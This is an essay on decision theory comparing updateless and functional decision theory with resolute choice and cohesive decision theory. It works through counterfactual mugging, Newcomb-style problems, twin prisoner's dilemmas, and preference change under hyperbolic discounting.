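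Finding the best policy is usually infeasible. Suppose an agent goes through ten rounds, and in each one it chooses one of two acts and then makes one of two possible observations. Depending on what it has observed so far, it can face 1,023 different situations in which it has to choose, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with more than 300 digits. *UDT1.01* adds that the prior must already contain all the information about how the world would respond to each policy, and that the theory does not explain where the agent gets this information.

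### Three ideas that can come apart

A UDT agent does not update on its observations. It chooses a policy instead of a single act. It also treats its decision as the output of an algorithm that may run in several places, including inside a predictor. Someone could accept one of these ideas and reject another, and they matter in different cases.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents decision problems as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A "mechanised" graph has one node for the agent's act and another for its policy, which determines how the agent acts on what it observes. A predictor's forecast depends on the policy node. Decision theories differ in which node the agent imagines setting, and in whether it holds its observations fixed while doing so.

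One test case uses two transparent boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, which is right 99% of the time, forecast that the agent would take only the second box on seeing it full. Otherwise it is empty. An agent that updates on seeing the second box full takes both, since this gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But the predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so such an agent can expect only about $11,000. An agent that takes just the second box when it is full, and the $1,000 when it is empty, can expect $990,010.

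Choosing a policy does not fix the problem by itself. Suppose the agent sees that the box is full and compares policies given that observation. The policy "take only the second box when it is full" gives it $1,000,000, and the policy "take both" gives it $1,001,000, because the box is full in both calculations. Similarly, if the agent conditions on Nesov's coin having landed tails, the policy of paying is worth −100. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing policies would change what an agent does if it conditions on its observations. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

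The agent must also do more than refuse to condition on its observation. If it simply chose a single act, it would have to do the same thing whatever it saw. Dai's original algorithm avoids this by choosing what to return on a particular input, which amounts to choosing one entry of a policy. This is enough for counterfactual mugging, where only one entry matters, but it can fail when several entries must be coordinated.

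Treating the decision as the output of an algorithm matters most when an agent faces a copy of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both players run the same source code, and neither observes anything that could tell them what the other will do, so updating is not at issue. An agent that thinks of its policy as something physical in its own machine should defect, because changing the policy would leave its twin unaffected. But if it thinks of the policy as the output of their shared code, a different output would appear in both machines, so it should cooperate.

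This idea also affects how early an agent's standpoint must be in the mugging. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a copy. As LessWrong points out, a causal agent able to commit itself before the scan would commit to paying, because its commitment would cause the copy to pay as well. After the scan it would refuse, even if it did not yet know the result of the toss, because it could no longer affect the copy. If the agent instead regards itself as choosing the output of the algorithm it shares with the copy, the timing of the scan makes no difference.

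### Functional decision theory

In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), the agent also chooses the output of its decision function wherever that function runs. Dai describes FDT as a variant of UDT from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MacDermott and colleagues analyze it as updatelessness combined with a "logical" notion of causation, under which changing an algorithm's output would change everything that depends on it. They treat FDT as choosing a whole policy, but note that Yudkowsky and Soares's version chooses only the output for the current observation. That version is closer in this respect to Dai's 2009 algorithm than to UDT1.1.

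Their comparison includes an agent that accepts logical causation but still updates, which they call "updateful FDT".

| Theory | When the second transparent box is full | Against a twin |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both | Defects |
| Evidential | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateful FDT | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateless causal | Takes only the second | Defects |
| Updateless evidential | Takes only the second | Cooperates |
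| FDT | Takes only the second | Cooperates |

Dai and Yudkowsky differ over how an agent should work out what depends on its decision. In Yudkowsky's approach, which follows causal decision theory, the agent draws a graph with a node for the output of its decision function, sets that node to some value and traces the effects. Dai leans toward the evidential approach, in which the agent asks how likely each history is, supposing its algorithm returns a given output. Soares, quoted on LessWrong, recalled that Dai does not endorse FDT's use of causal graphs. Soares thought Dai was waiting for a method based on conditioning, with probabilities that reflect the agent's uncertainty about mathematics.

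An algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so under both approaches, an agent that considers an output it will not return is supposing something impossible. MacDermott and colleagues object that nobody has yet explained how an agent could learn, from observation or experiment, what would follow from such a supposition in FDT's graphs. They suggest that an updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary probabilities and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. Dai meant UDT itself to be evidential. MacDermott and colleagues tentatively consider its notion of dependence closer to FDT's, but neither theory has a formal definition that would settle how to classify UDT.

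Even if UDT leans toward evidential reasoning, it does not always choose as ordinary evidential decision theory does, as a case from *UDT1.01* shows. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. Omega sends the owner a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An owner who follows ordinary evidential decision theory pays on receiving the letter because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, though it does nothing to protect the house. Owners with a policy of paying get the letter 99% of the time and lose $199 on average, $99 of it to Omega. Owners with a policy of refusing lose $100 on average, all of it to termites. A UDT agent therefore refuses, even though refusing after getting the letter is conclusive evidence of termites.

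### Dai's own assessment

Dai has become less confident in the theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalls that it looked like a clear advance in the early days because it seemed to solve several problems at once, including counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a twin, and anthropic reasoning (what to believe when one might be any of several observers). He now says he is "really not sure" that UDT is on the right track. He lists seven problems he was working on, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory, and he thinks most of them are wide open. A commenter developing a related theory of learning agents replied that progress since then had supported the intuition behind UDT, though not the old attempts to formalize it. Dai remained skeptical.

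One of the seven problems concerns a population of mostly UDT agents and a few causal agents whom nobody can identify. The agents meet in random pairs and play a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 90% of them follow UDT, and that a player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, more than the 1 they would get if they all defected. But the causal agents, who defect, average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

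This is awkward for anyone who defends these theories by their results. *On Functional Decision Theory* says the intuition behind Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is that we should judge whether a pattern of behavior is rational by how good it is for the agent. But in this population, a causal agent would have good reason not to become a UDT agent, so Dai asks on what basis we can call UDT an advance. Another commenter did not think the problem was serious. He argued that it is always an advantage if others think their choices are linked to yours when you know they are not.

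Dai also doubts that we know how to make an agent updateless about mathematics. A real agent is uncertain about mathematical facts as well as coin tosses, and it learns those facts by calculating. If a predictor's behavior depends on how the agent would respond to a calculation, the reasons for not updating on a coin toss seem to apply to the calculation's result too. But an agent that never updates on mathematics must choose its policy using its earliest and least informed guesses. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that such an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about math. An agent that calculates before choosing faces what Dai calls the commitment races problem, in which other agents may commit first and it may then have to adapt to their choices.

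## A plan the agent adopted and a plan it would have adopted

Resolute choice and UDT can both require an act that looks worse than the alternative when the agent considers only what can still happen. They differ in where the plan comes from. A resolute agent keeps a plan that it made earlier. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen describes his 1990 book as arguing that rational agents can follow plans they "have deliberately adopted". An updateless agent follows the policy that is best from a prior standpoint, even if it never occupied that standpoint or made any plan.

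Gauthier discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka in which the agent must actually adopt a plan to benefit from it. A rich donor will put $1 million in your account at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day and do no lasting harm. The donor is very good at reading intentions, and what you do in the morning doesn't affect whether he pays. Gauthier thinks that you should form the intention and then drink, because refusing would be incompatible with the commitment that won you the money.

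Now suppose you sleep through midnight and first hear of the offer at breakfast. You had no intention for the donor to read, so he paid nothing, and neither a resolute agent nor an updateless one has any reason to drink. Suppose instead that the donor pays if he forecasts that you will drink on hearing of the offer at breakfast. A resolute agent still has no plan to keep, so it refuses, and a donor who forecasts well will have paid it nothing. An updateless agent drinks, because agents with a policy of drinking in this situation usually get the million.

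### Newcomb's problem and the time of planning

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

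Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the causal and evidential rules so that they differ in a single term. Let *K* stand for the facts that an act *a* cannot influence, and let *EU*(*a*, *K*) be the expected utility of the act given those facts. The two rules are then

$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid a)\, EU(a, K)$$

$$V_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_{K} P(K)\, EU(a, K)$$

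Once the predictor has acted, *K* includes whether the opaque box is full. An evidential agent treats taking one box as strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so it values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. A causal agent uses the same probability *q* of a full box for both acts, so it values taking one box at $1,000,000*q* and taking both at $1,000 more.

A resolute agent can use either rule to compare whole plans. With the causal rule, the result depends on when it compares them. If it plans before the predictor examines it, its plan helps cause the prediction. A plan to take one box then raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, so the agent adopts that plan and keeps to it. If the agent starts planning only after the prediction, its plan can't affect what is in the box. It therefore plans to take both boxes, and resoluteness only makes it carry out that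 plan.

McClennen's definition does not specify how an agent values plans, so we can apply it with both rules and compare the results with those for updateless agents. In the table, the updateless causal and evidential agents judge policies from the beginning of their lives.

| Agent | Considers the problem before the prediction | Considers it only after the prediction | Prediction came before the agent existed |
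|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute, causal | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Resolute, evidential | One box | One box | One box |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | One box |
| UDT | One box | One box | One box |

In the middle column, the updateless causal agent takes one box because the prediction had not yet been made when its life began, even though it had not heard of Newcomb's problem at that time. The last column uses a case from Meacham (2010). *Binding and Its Consequences* describes a predictor that makes its forecast before the agent is born. Meacham points out that even a causal agent that can bind itself will then take both boxes, because nothing it does can influence the prediction. The same is true of an updateless causal agent if its standpoint is no earlier than its birth. A UDT agent takes one box as long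 as the prediction depends on what its algorithm would return, because it considers this dependence even without causal influence.

An evidential planner must adopt its plan before it learns what the boxes contain, whereas a causal planner must do so before the prediction. If both boxes are transparent, an agent that first considers the problem while looking at the million will plan to take both, whichever of the two rules it uses. Meacham notes that an evidential agent able to bind itself would commit, before seeing inside, to taking one box.

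For a causal agent, choosing a whole plan too late can be worse than making each choice as it comes. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* gives an example with two boxes. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box. The agent can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor infallibly foresees the agent's choice but not how the coin will land. The agent then bets on whether the predictor correctly foresaw how many boxes the agent would take. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

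An agent that makes the two choices separately can take one box and then bet that the prediction was right, which earns it $125. An agent that chooses a whole plan at once cannot settle on this combination. Once it expects to take one box, it also expects to find $100 there, so it would expect $175 from taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong. On the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz considers, the only plan it can rationally choose is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which earns $75 on average. If the agent had planned before the prediction, it could have chosen the $125 combination, because the prediction would have depended on the plan.

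### A causal agent that rewrites itself

A causal agent that can foresee Newcomb's problem has a reason to change how it decides. Suppose a predictor scans the agent on Monday and either fills the opaque box in a first pair of boxes or leaves it empty. On Tuesday, the agent can rewrite its decision rule. On Wednesday, a second predictor scans the agent and prepares another pair of boxes, and on Thursday the agent chooses from both pairs.

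On Tuesday, the agent considers what each possible new rule would cause. The second predictor will scan the rewritten agent, so a rule of taking one box from that predictor is worth $990,000, compared with $11,000 for a rule of taking both. But no new rule can change what the first predictor saw on Monday, so taking only one of its boxes would lose $1,000. The agent therefore adopts a rule of taking one box when the predictor's information dates from after the rewriting, and both boxes when it dates from before.

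The date of the scan matters more than the date of the forecast. If the second predictor had used Monday's scan, the agent would take both of its boxes too, even though the forecast was made on Wednesday. The first predictor may also be able to tell from its scan how the agent will rewrite itself. If so, it leaves its box empty, and the agent can expect only $11,000 from that predictor. An agent that had followed UDT all along would expect $990,000 from each predictor. The rewritten agent cannot make up the difference by rewriting itself again, because under its new rule it has no reason to reconsider Monday's boxes.

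Rewriting can make an agent act as a resolute one would, but it is not the same as being resolute. Meacham distinguishes two senses in which an agent might bind itself. It might have an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a whole course of action, or it might have the willpower to carry out whatever it plans. Willpower alone does not help an agent that continues to follow causal decision theory at every choice, because it will plan only what it would have done anyway. If it plans something else and carries it out, it no longer follows the theory. The resolute causal agent in the table uses the causal rule to compare plans, but not to decide at each step whether to continue with them.

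### Counterfactual mugging with and without warning

In Nesov's case, Omega tells the agent about the offer only after the coin has landed tails. If Omega instead explains everything before the toss, a resolute agent that maximizes expected utility adopts the plan to pay, and it hands over the $100 if the coin lands tails. A causal planner adopts that plan only if Omega makes its prediction afterward. If Omega has already made its prediction, planning to pay does not affect the reward and costs $50 on average, so the causal planner plans to refuse.

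In the original case, a resolute agent has no earlier plan to follow. It can make a plan after Omega's announcement, but by then it knows that the coin landed tails, so a plan to pay is worth −$100. It refuses, just as a naive or sophisticated agent would. A UDT agent pays with or without the warning because it compares the same policies using the same probabilities in both cases.

A resolute agent could prepare for such surprises by adopting a very general plan. At twenty, she might resolve that whenever a situation surprises her, she will do what she would have planned had she thought of it beforehand. If Omega later approaches her after a toss, she has an actual plan that requires her to pay. Her behavior may then be hard to distinguish from an updateless agent's. But if she evaluates plans by their causal effects, her resolution has the same limit as the rewritten agent's rule. It gives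 her no reason to pay if Omega based its prediction on what she was like at nineteen.

Her resolution also works only if she remembers it. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the philosopher Adrian Piper points out that carrying out an earlier plan requires memory and the ability to evaluate. An updateless agent could forget all its plans and still work out the best policy again, but it would need to know which probabilities to start from, and these may be harder to recover than a plan.

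### Whether losing the toss cancels the plan

When Omega gives a warning, the resolute agent does have a plan, but McClennen and Gauthier each set conditions on when an agent should keep its plan. They wrote before Nesov described counterfactual mugging, so we have to apply their conditions to it ourselves.

McClennen's condition is that the earlier and later selves both do better with resoluteness than without it. According to Piper, he thought the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier resolve when resolute choice gives the best outcome within the person. In Jaffray's urn example, the later self has this incentive because resoluteness leaves it a dollar better off. The self that loses Omega's toss has no such incentive if we count only what it actually gets, so under McClennen's condition it is not bound by the plan.

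We could instead count both possible later selves, the one that wins $10,000 and the one that loses $100. Together they gain $9,900, but the winner cannot compensate the loser because only one of them will exist. We could also ask what the later self would have wanted before it knew the result. It would have wanted to pay, but this only repeats the calculation the earlier self made when it adopted the plan. On this reading, the later self no longer has a separate interest for the condition to protect.

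Gauthier's view is harder to apply because he states his requirement in two ways that give different answers here. He says that it is rational to make a commitment, and to act on it, if the agent expects this to make its life go better than making no commitment. Before the toss, the commitment to pay meets this condition because its expected value is $4,950. But he also says that a rational agent cannot commit itself to acts if it believes that "performing them would leave me worse off than had I not committed myself." The agent knows before the toss that it will have to pay only if it loses, and that it will then be $100 worse off, so the second statement rules out the commitment.

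The two statements agree in Gauthier's farming example. The farmer has to help his neighbor only if she has already helped him, so whenever he has to act, he has already benefited from the commitment. In the mugging, the agent pays in the case where it has gained nothing from the commitment.

Either condition costs the agent money if Omega can foresee its effect. An agent that will consider itself released after tails will not pay, so Omega gives it nothing after heads, and its expected gain falls from $4,950 to zero.

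Gauthier raises a related difficulty. An agent may get the benefit it expected from a commitment but also suffer an unforeseen side effect that leaves it worse off overall. He thinks his account of policies can resolve such cases, but he leaves the details for another occasion. Treating the payment as part of a wider policy could also help in the mugging. Suppose Omega announces a series of ten tosses on the same terms and the first one lands tails. If the agent will pay every time it loses, the policy has cost it $100 so far and the other nine tosses are worth $44,550 in expectation, so paying passes Gauthier's test.

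However, the agent runs into a problem if it knows which offer is the last. If all ten tosses land tails, the final payment would leave the agent $1,000 worse off than if it had never adopted the policy, so the test allows it to refuse. Omega foresees this, so after nine tails the tenth toss offers no chance of a reward. No future gain then justifies the ninth payment, so the test allows the agent to refuse that too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier payment. An agent that applies Gauthier's test before each payment ends up with nothing, whereas one that keeps to its original plan gains $49,500 on average.

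### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham proposed a rule under which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it could have bound itself or ever thought of doing so. He calls it cohesive decision theory. The rule compares "comprehensive strategies", each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. A decision problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, its current utilities and the acts available to it. The value of a strategy *S* is

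$$CoEU(S) = \sum_{i} ic(w_i : S)\, iu(w_i)$$

where each *w* is a complete way the world might turn out, *iu* gives the agent's initial utilities, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is its initial probability for *w* on the supposition that it follows *S*. In the evidential version, this is an ordinary conditional probability. In the causal version, it reflects only what following the strategy would bring about. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that this strategy assigns to its present situation.

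Meacham says that his rule, unlike the proposals of McClennen and Gauthier, does not require willpower, foresight or any earlier commitment. Isaacs and Levinstein likewise explain that a cohesive agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because this fits "a hypothetical prior plan", not because it would be good news. The evidential version also pays in counterfactual mugging, even if it had no warning. It compares strategies using its initial probability of one half for heads, although it now knows that the coin landed tails.

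A cohesive agent can still learn. What it has learned is part of the decision problem it faces, so its strategy can assign one act if it has seen heads and another if it has seen tails. As in UDT1.1, the evidence affects which part of the strategy applies, but not how the agent ranks strategies. This is why Dai and Sylvester Kollin both regard Meacham's theory as equivalent to updateless causal or evidential decision theory, depending on which kind of supposition it uses.

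The theory lacks UDT's view of the agent as an algorithm that may run in several places, so a causal cohesive agent defects against an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Meacham suggests an extension in which a "global" strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. This would help Dai's two numbered copies, which share the aim of choosing different letters, because the best global strategy can assign A to one and B to the other. It would not make selfish twins cooperate, because the global strategy that is best for one twin has that twin defect while the other cooperates. If each twin follows its own best global strategy, both defect.

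Meacham also has to explain what the initial probabilities are. They could be the first ones the agent ever had, but he finds that choice arbitrary. It also makes the agent's behavior depend on what it happened to know at the start. In one of his examples, an agent is born knowing what the boxes contain. An evidential agent then takes both boxes even if it can bind itself, because it was never uncertain about the contents.

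Meacham prefers to use the probabilities that the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. No actual person has ever been in that position, so the plan is more hypothetical than one that someone could have made but didn't. A third possibility is to use the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Meacham also gives a version for an agent that is unsure what its initial probabilities were. The agent averages over the possibilities, weighting each by how likely it now thinks it is, and uses its current utilities instead of its initial ones.

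A hypothetical plan can also be one that the agent does not expect to follow. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but thinks she will probably start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink. Cohesive decision theory evaluates this strategy as if she will follow it, so it recommends going. Meacham considers this counterintuitive. Gauthier holds that an agent can sincerely intend only what it believes it will do, so his agent could not form this plan if it expected to fail.

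### Choosing a plan and sticking to it

A 2026 proposal for classifying decision theories treats resoluteness and updatelessness as answers to different questions. Updatelessness concerns the standpoint from which an agent selects its policy, while resoluteness concerns whether the agent keeps to its plan if it later prefers something else. A resolute agent keeps to the plan, though it may update its beliefs along the way. On this view, an agent could also select a policy from a standpoint before its observations and then execute it without working it out again.

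An updateless agent often doesn't need resolve. If it recalculates with the same prior probabilities and utilities, and breaks ties in the same way, it will arrive at the same policy. But if it has learned more mathematics since it first chose, recalculating can produce a different policy. Its designer must then decide whether the agent should follow the old policy or the new one.

Resolve also matters when no policy is best. Meacham discusses a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking another piece always looks better than refusing it, since no single piece determines whether she accepts finitely or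 infinitely many. If Eve follows standard causal or evidential decision theory, she therefore takes them all and ends up with −9.

As a whole policy, stopping somewhere is better for Eve than taking every piece. But no stopping point is best, because stopping after 101 pieces is slightly better than stopping after 100, and 102 is better still. Meacham deals with this by allowing any policy whose value is close enough to the upper limit of 1. A cohesive Eve may therefore stop after piece 100, but she may also take piece 101, because some acceptable policy includes it. The same is true of every later piece, so she could take them all without violating the rule at any step. If Eve is resolute and has actually decided to stop after 100 pieces, she must refuse the next one.

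## When the agent's preferences change

Eve's preferences stay the same at every piece of the apple, but those of Ulysses change, as do those of someone who resolves at night to get up early and turns off the alarm in the morning. Resolute choice can describe such people because McClennen allows each self to have its own preferences. UDT cannot, because it gives the agent a single utility function that never changes.

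### Information, tastes and indexical values

The term "preference change" covers several different things. Before her test, the doctor prefers prescribing to waiting, and after a negative result she prefers waiting. Her ranking of the two acts has reversed because she learned something, but how much she cares about each possible outcome for the patient has not changed.

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, contrast this with a fundamental change, such as when a child who wants to be a firefighter grows up to prefer tax accountancy. They argue that people sometimes do change fundamentally, although traditional decision theory assumes stable preferences and one could insist that the child only learned more about the two jobs. The philosopher L. A. Paul has drawn attention to experiences that cause fundamental changes. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision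 theory II* (2014) explains that a "personally transformative" experience may change your utility function without teaching you anything new.

Indexical values depend on who the agent is or what time it is. A discussion of Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* includes an example of an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterward, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects to become both copies, so it hopes the one who chooses will give the other two units. But that copy is also an egoist, so it takes the one unit for itself.

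We can separate these cases by writing *u*(*h*) for the value an agent assigns to a complete history *h*. When the doctor reads her test result, the probabilities change and *u* stays the same. When the firefighter becomes an accountant, a different function replaces *u*. The egoist's values have the form *u*(*h*, *i*, *t*), where *i* is who the egoist is and *t* is the present time. This function never changes, but its ranking of histories changes as *i* or *t* changes.

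### Ten today or fifteen tomorrow

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. Bermúdez (2018), in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, points out that someone who discounts this way and prefers $10 today to $11 tomorrow must also prefer $10 in 100 days to $11 in 101 days. But many people who would not wait until tomorrow for the extra dollar would wait from day 100 to day 101. Psychologists model this with hyperbolic discounting, under which a day of delay reduces the value by a larger proportion the sooner it comes.

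Suppose an agent values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days, and can choose between a reward of 10 on day 10 and a reward of 15 on day 11.

| | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on day 0 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
| Value on day 9 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 |
| Value on day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

The agent prefers the larger reward before day 9, is indifferent on day 9, and prefers the smaller reward on day 10. It has learned nothing and acquired no new taste, and it has used the same formula throughout. The change is therefore indexical, meaning that it comes only from the agent's position in time.

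Exponential discounting does not always prevent such reversals. In his review of the volume that Bermúdez edited, Richard Pettigrew reports that the psychologists Leonard Green and Joel Myerson found that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. If the 15 loses 40% of its value per day of delay and the 10 loses 50%, the agent prefers the 15 on day 9, by 5.4 to 5, and the 10 on day 10, by 10 to 9.

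The naive agent plans on day 0 to wait for the 15, but on day 10 it takes the 10. The sophisticated agent foresees this, but if it can't bind itself, it also ends up with 10. Bermúdez's version adds a costly commitment. Suppose the agent can sign a contract on day 0 that guarantees it the larger reward, less a fee of 2. The sophisticated agent signs, because on day 0 it values 13 on day 11 at 1.08 and 10 on day 10 at only 0.91. It would accept any fee up to about 4.09. The resolute agent waits without signing and collects the full 15.

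Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne, whose chapter Pettigrew discusses, object that resolute choice applies only to people with perfect self-control. They also object to sophisticated choice, because people sometimes resist temptation and so should not be certain that they will give in. In their generalization, the agent assigns a probability to each of its later choices. With a fee of 2, the agent in this example should sign unless it thinks it has more than about a 51% chance of waiting.

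Whether waiting satisfies McClennen's condition of mutual gain depends on the contract. Without a contract, an agent who lacks resolve takes the 10, which its day-10 self values at 10. Waiting is worth only 7.5 to that self, so it loses by being resolute. If the contract is available for a fee of 2, an agent who lacks resolve signs it, and its day-10 self is left with 13 tomorrow, which it values at 6.5. Resolute waiting avoids the fee, so both selves gain. If the fee is above 4.09, the earlier self would not sign, and the later self again has nothing to gain from resoluteness. The later self therefore has a reason to cooperate only if the earlier self would otherwise have signed the contract. Even then, as in Jaffray's urn example, the later self would do better by switching, which here means taking the 10.

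Pettigrew also describes a dilemma that Johanna Thoma raises for accounts that treat a person as a team of selves. If the selves are separate, as DiGiovanni holds in *Against dynamic consistency*, rationality cannot require the day-10 self to serve the others. If they are stages of one person, it is unclear why the newest preferences should not replace the old ones.

### A utility function fixed for all time

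A complete history doesn't mark any day as today. Before a UDT agent can face the choice between 10 and 15, someone has to decide how much the agent values each history. If we use its values from day 0, the best policy is to wait, and on day 10 the agent waits. If we use its values from day 10, the best policy is to take the 10, and the agent never planned to do anything else. In both cases the agent has no temptation to resist, because the choice of values settles the conflict between its day 0 and day 10 preferences before UDT is applied.

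Dai acknowledges this in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. The first of the seven problems it lists is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, so an agent that had them and could rewrite itself would want to change them. UDT avoids the problem only because its utility function takes whole histories as input, with no marker for "me" or "now". Humans seem to have indexical values, and Dai does not know what to do about that. He has explained that a UDT agent can care more about one copy of itself than another, provided this ranking stays fixed whatever the agent observes.

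The choice of utility function affects decisions even when nobody's values change. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, showed that agents in problems about self-location decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic toward one another. Suppose a fair coin toss creates one agent on heads and two identical agents on tails. Without learning the result, each agent may buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If the agents care about their total winnings, they should pay up to 67 cents, since two of them collect on tails. If they care about average winnings, they should pay only up to 50 cents. Both calculations use a probability of one half for tails.

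Dai has also suggested that the missing indexical values may explain why UDT's recommendations seem bizarre to many people. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, for example, he imagines a variant of UDT that starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. This agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. It still gives heads a probability of one half, but once it has seen tails, it is indifferent to the person who would have won the $10,000. A branch drops out of the comparison if the agent does not care what happens there, just as it would if its probability were zero. Keeping the old probabilities therefore makes no difference if the agent's concern narrows with each observation.

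Someone who refuses to pay Omega might therefore have different values from a UDT agent rather than a worse decision theory. Different values do not explain every disagreement, however. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cares nothing for its twin can still gain by cooperating if the twin will do the same. Dai is unsure whether a person should pay Omega, but he is more confident that people should build AIs that would.

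### Extending UDT to changing values

One could try to repair UDT by letting the agent's earliest preferences govern all later ones. Dai compares two forms of this idea. If an agent whose concern narrows with each observation could rewrite itself, it would freeze its current values, since that serves them best. But a person might decide that the narrowing was a mistake and return to the values she had before it. If Dai's imagined agent returned to its values from before its first observation, it would stop being selfish and care about everyone again. Dai defends neither option, and mentions that we might even keep our "irrational" way of deciding because we value having one that is not too alien.

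Giving the earliest preferences authority assumes that they should have it. It would require the tax accountant to fight fires. It also gives odd results for hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the agent keeps its day-0 values, which divide every reward by one plus the number of days from day 0 to the reward. On day 0, it will wait less than half a day to get 15 instead of 10. On day 1,000, it will wait 500 days, because 15/1,501 is slightly more than 10/1,001. The agent will now wait about a thousand times longer for the same gain, only because more time has passed since day 0.

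In reply to Dai, Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing a related theory of learning agents, compared indexical values to hyperbolic discounting. In both cases, copies of one agent at different times or places disagree about what is valuable. She thought rational agents should settle such disagreements by negotiating internally until they become fully coherent. This resembles McClennen's cooperation between selves and faces the same difficulty, since the agent on day 10 has nothing to gain from negotiating if the earlier self could not have bound it.

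The other approach treats a change of values as one more observation, so a policy can specify what to do if the agent's tastes change. Meacham's cohesive decision theory already has this form, because its strategies can respond to the agent's current utilities. However, its standard version ranks strategies by the agent's initial utilities, so a later preference affects the choice only if the initial ones give it weight. For example, a child might want whatever career she will like as an adult. Since she does not mind which taste she ends up with, her best policy is to become a firefighter if she still wants to and an accountant if she prefers that. Ulysses does mind how his tastes change, so his best policy will not satisfy the wishes that the Sirens give him.

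If each self's preferences are to count in their own right, the agent needs a way to compare them. In the choice between 10 and 15, adding the values from day 0 and day 10 favors taking the 10, by 10.91 to 8.75. But the day-10 self dominates that sum only because its numbers are larger. If we rescale the values so that each self's favorite option is worth 1, waiting is worth 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 and taking the 10 is worth about 0.73 + 1 = 1.73, so the agent should wait. We can't work out which scale is right from the two selves' preferences. Pettigrew proposes something similar for people, comparing a person to an activist group whose members take turns in charge. The current leader may give her own preferences extra weight but must also consider everyone else's. He thinks this will often require a tempted self to resist. With the rescaled values, though, giving the day-10 self 10% more weight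 is enough to make it take the 10.

### Temptation as a Newcomb problem

Other writers have looked for a reason to resist temptation that people can accept given the preferences they have while tempted. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control* (2012), George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who pioneered the study of hyperbolic discounting, argues that a good model must explain how people can pay full attention to a temptation and still resist it by choosing the prospect they currently value most. This rules out explanations in which people resist through a separate force of willpower or by diverting their attention from the tempting option.

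Arif Ahmed offers a reason of this kind in *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018). In Pettigrew's summary, you have just watched one episode of a television program during your coffee break and are tempted to watch another. You will face the same choice in every coffee break of your working life. You would now rather give in today but resist on all later occasions, because you feel the temptation only when it is in front of you. Ahmed doubts that resisting today would do much to cause you to resist later, but he thinks it is evidence that you will.

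The choice between 10 and 15 shows how strong the evidence must be. Suppose that after day 10, the same choice comes up every two days, seven more times. Waiting today costs the agent 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 by its current values. If it also waits on the seven later occasions instead of giving in, it gains, again by its current values,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{7}\left(\frac{15}{2+2k}-\frac{10}{1+2k}\right)\approx 2.67$$

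An evidential agent therefore waits if waiting today raises the probability that it will wait on each later occasion by at least 94 percentage points. With thirty later occasions, the gain is about 5.72, and an increase of 44 points is enough. A causal agent that thinks today's choice has no effect on the later ones takes the 10 however many later occasions there are.

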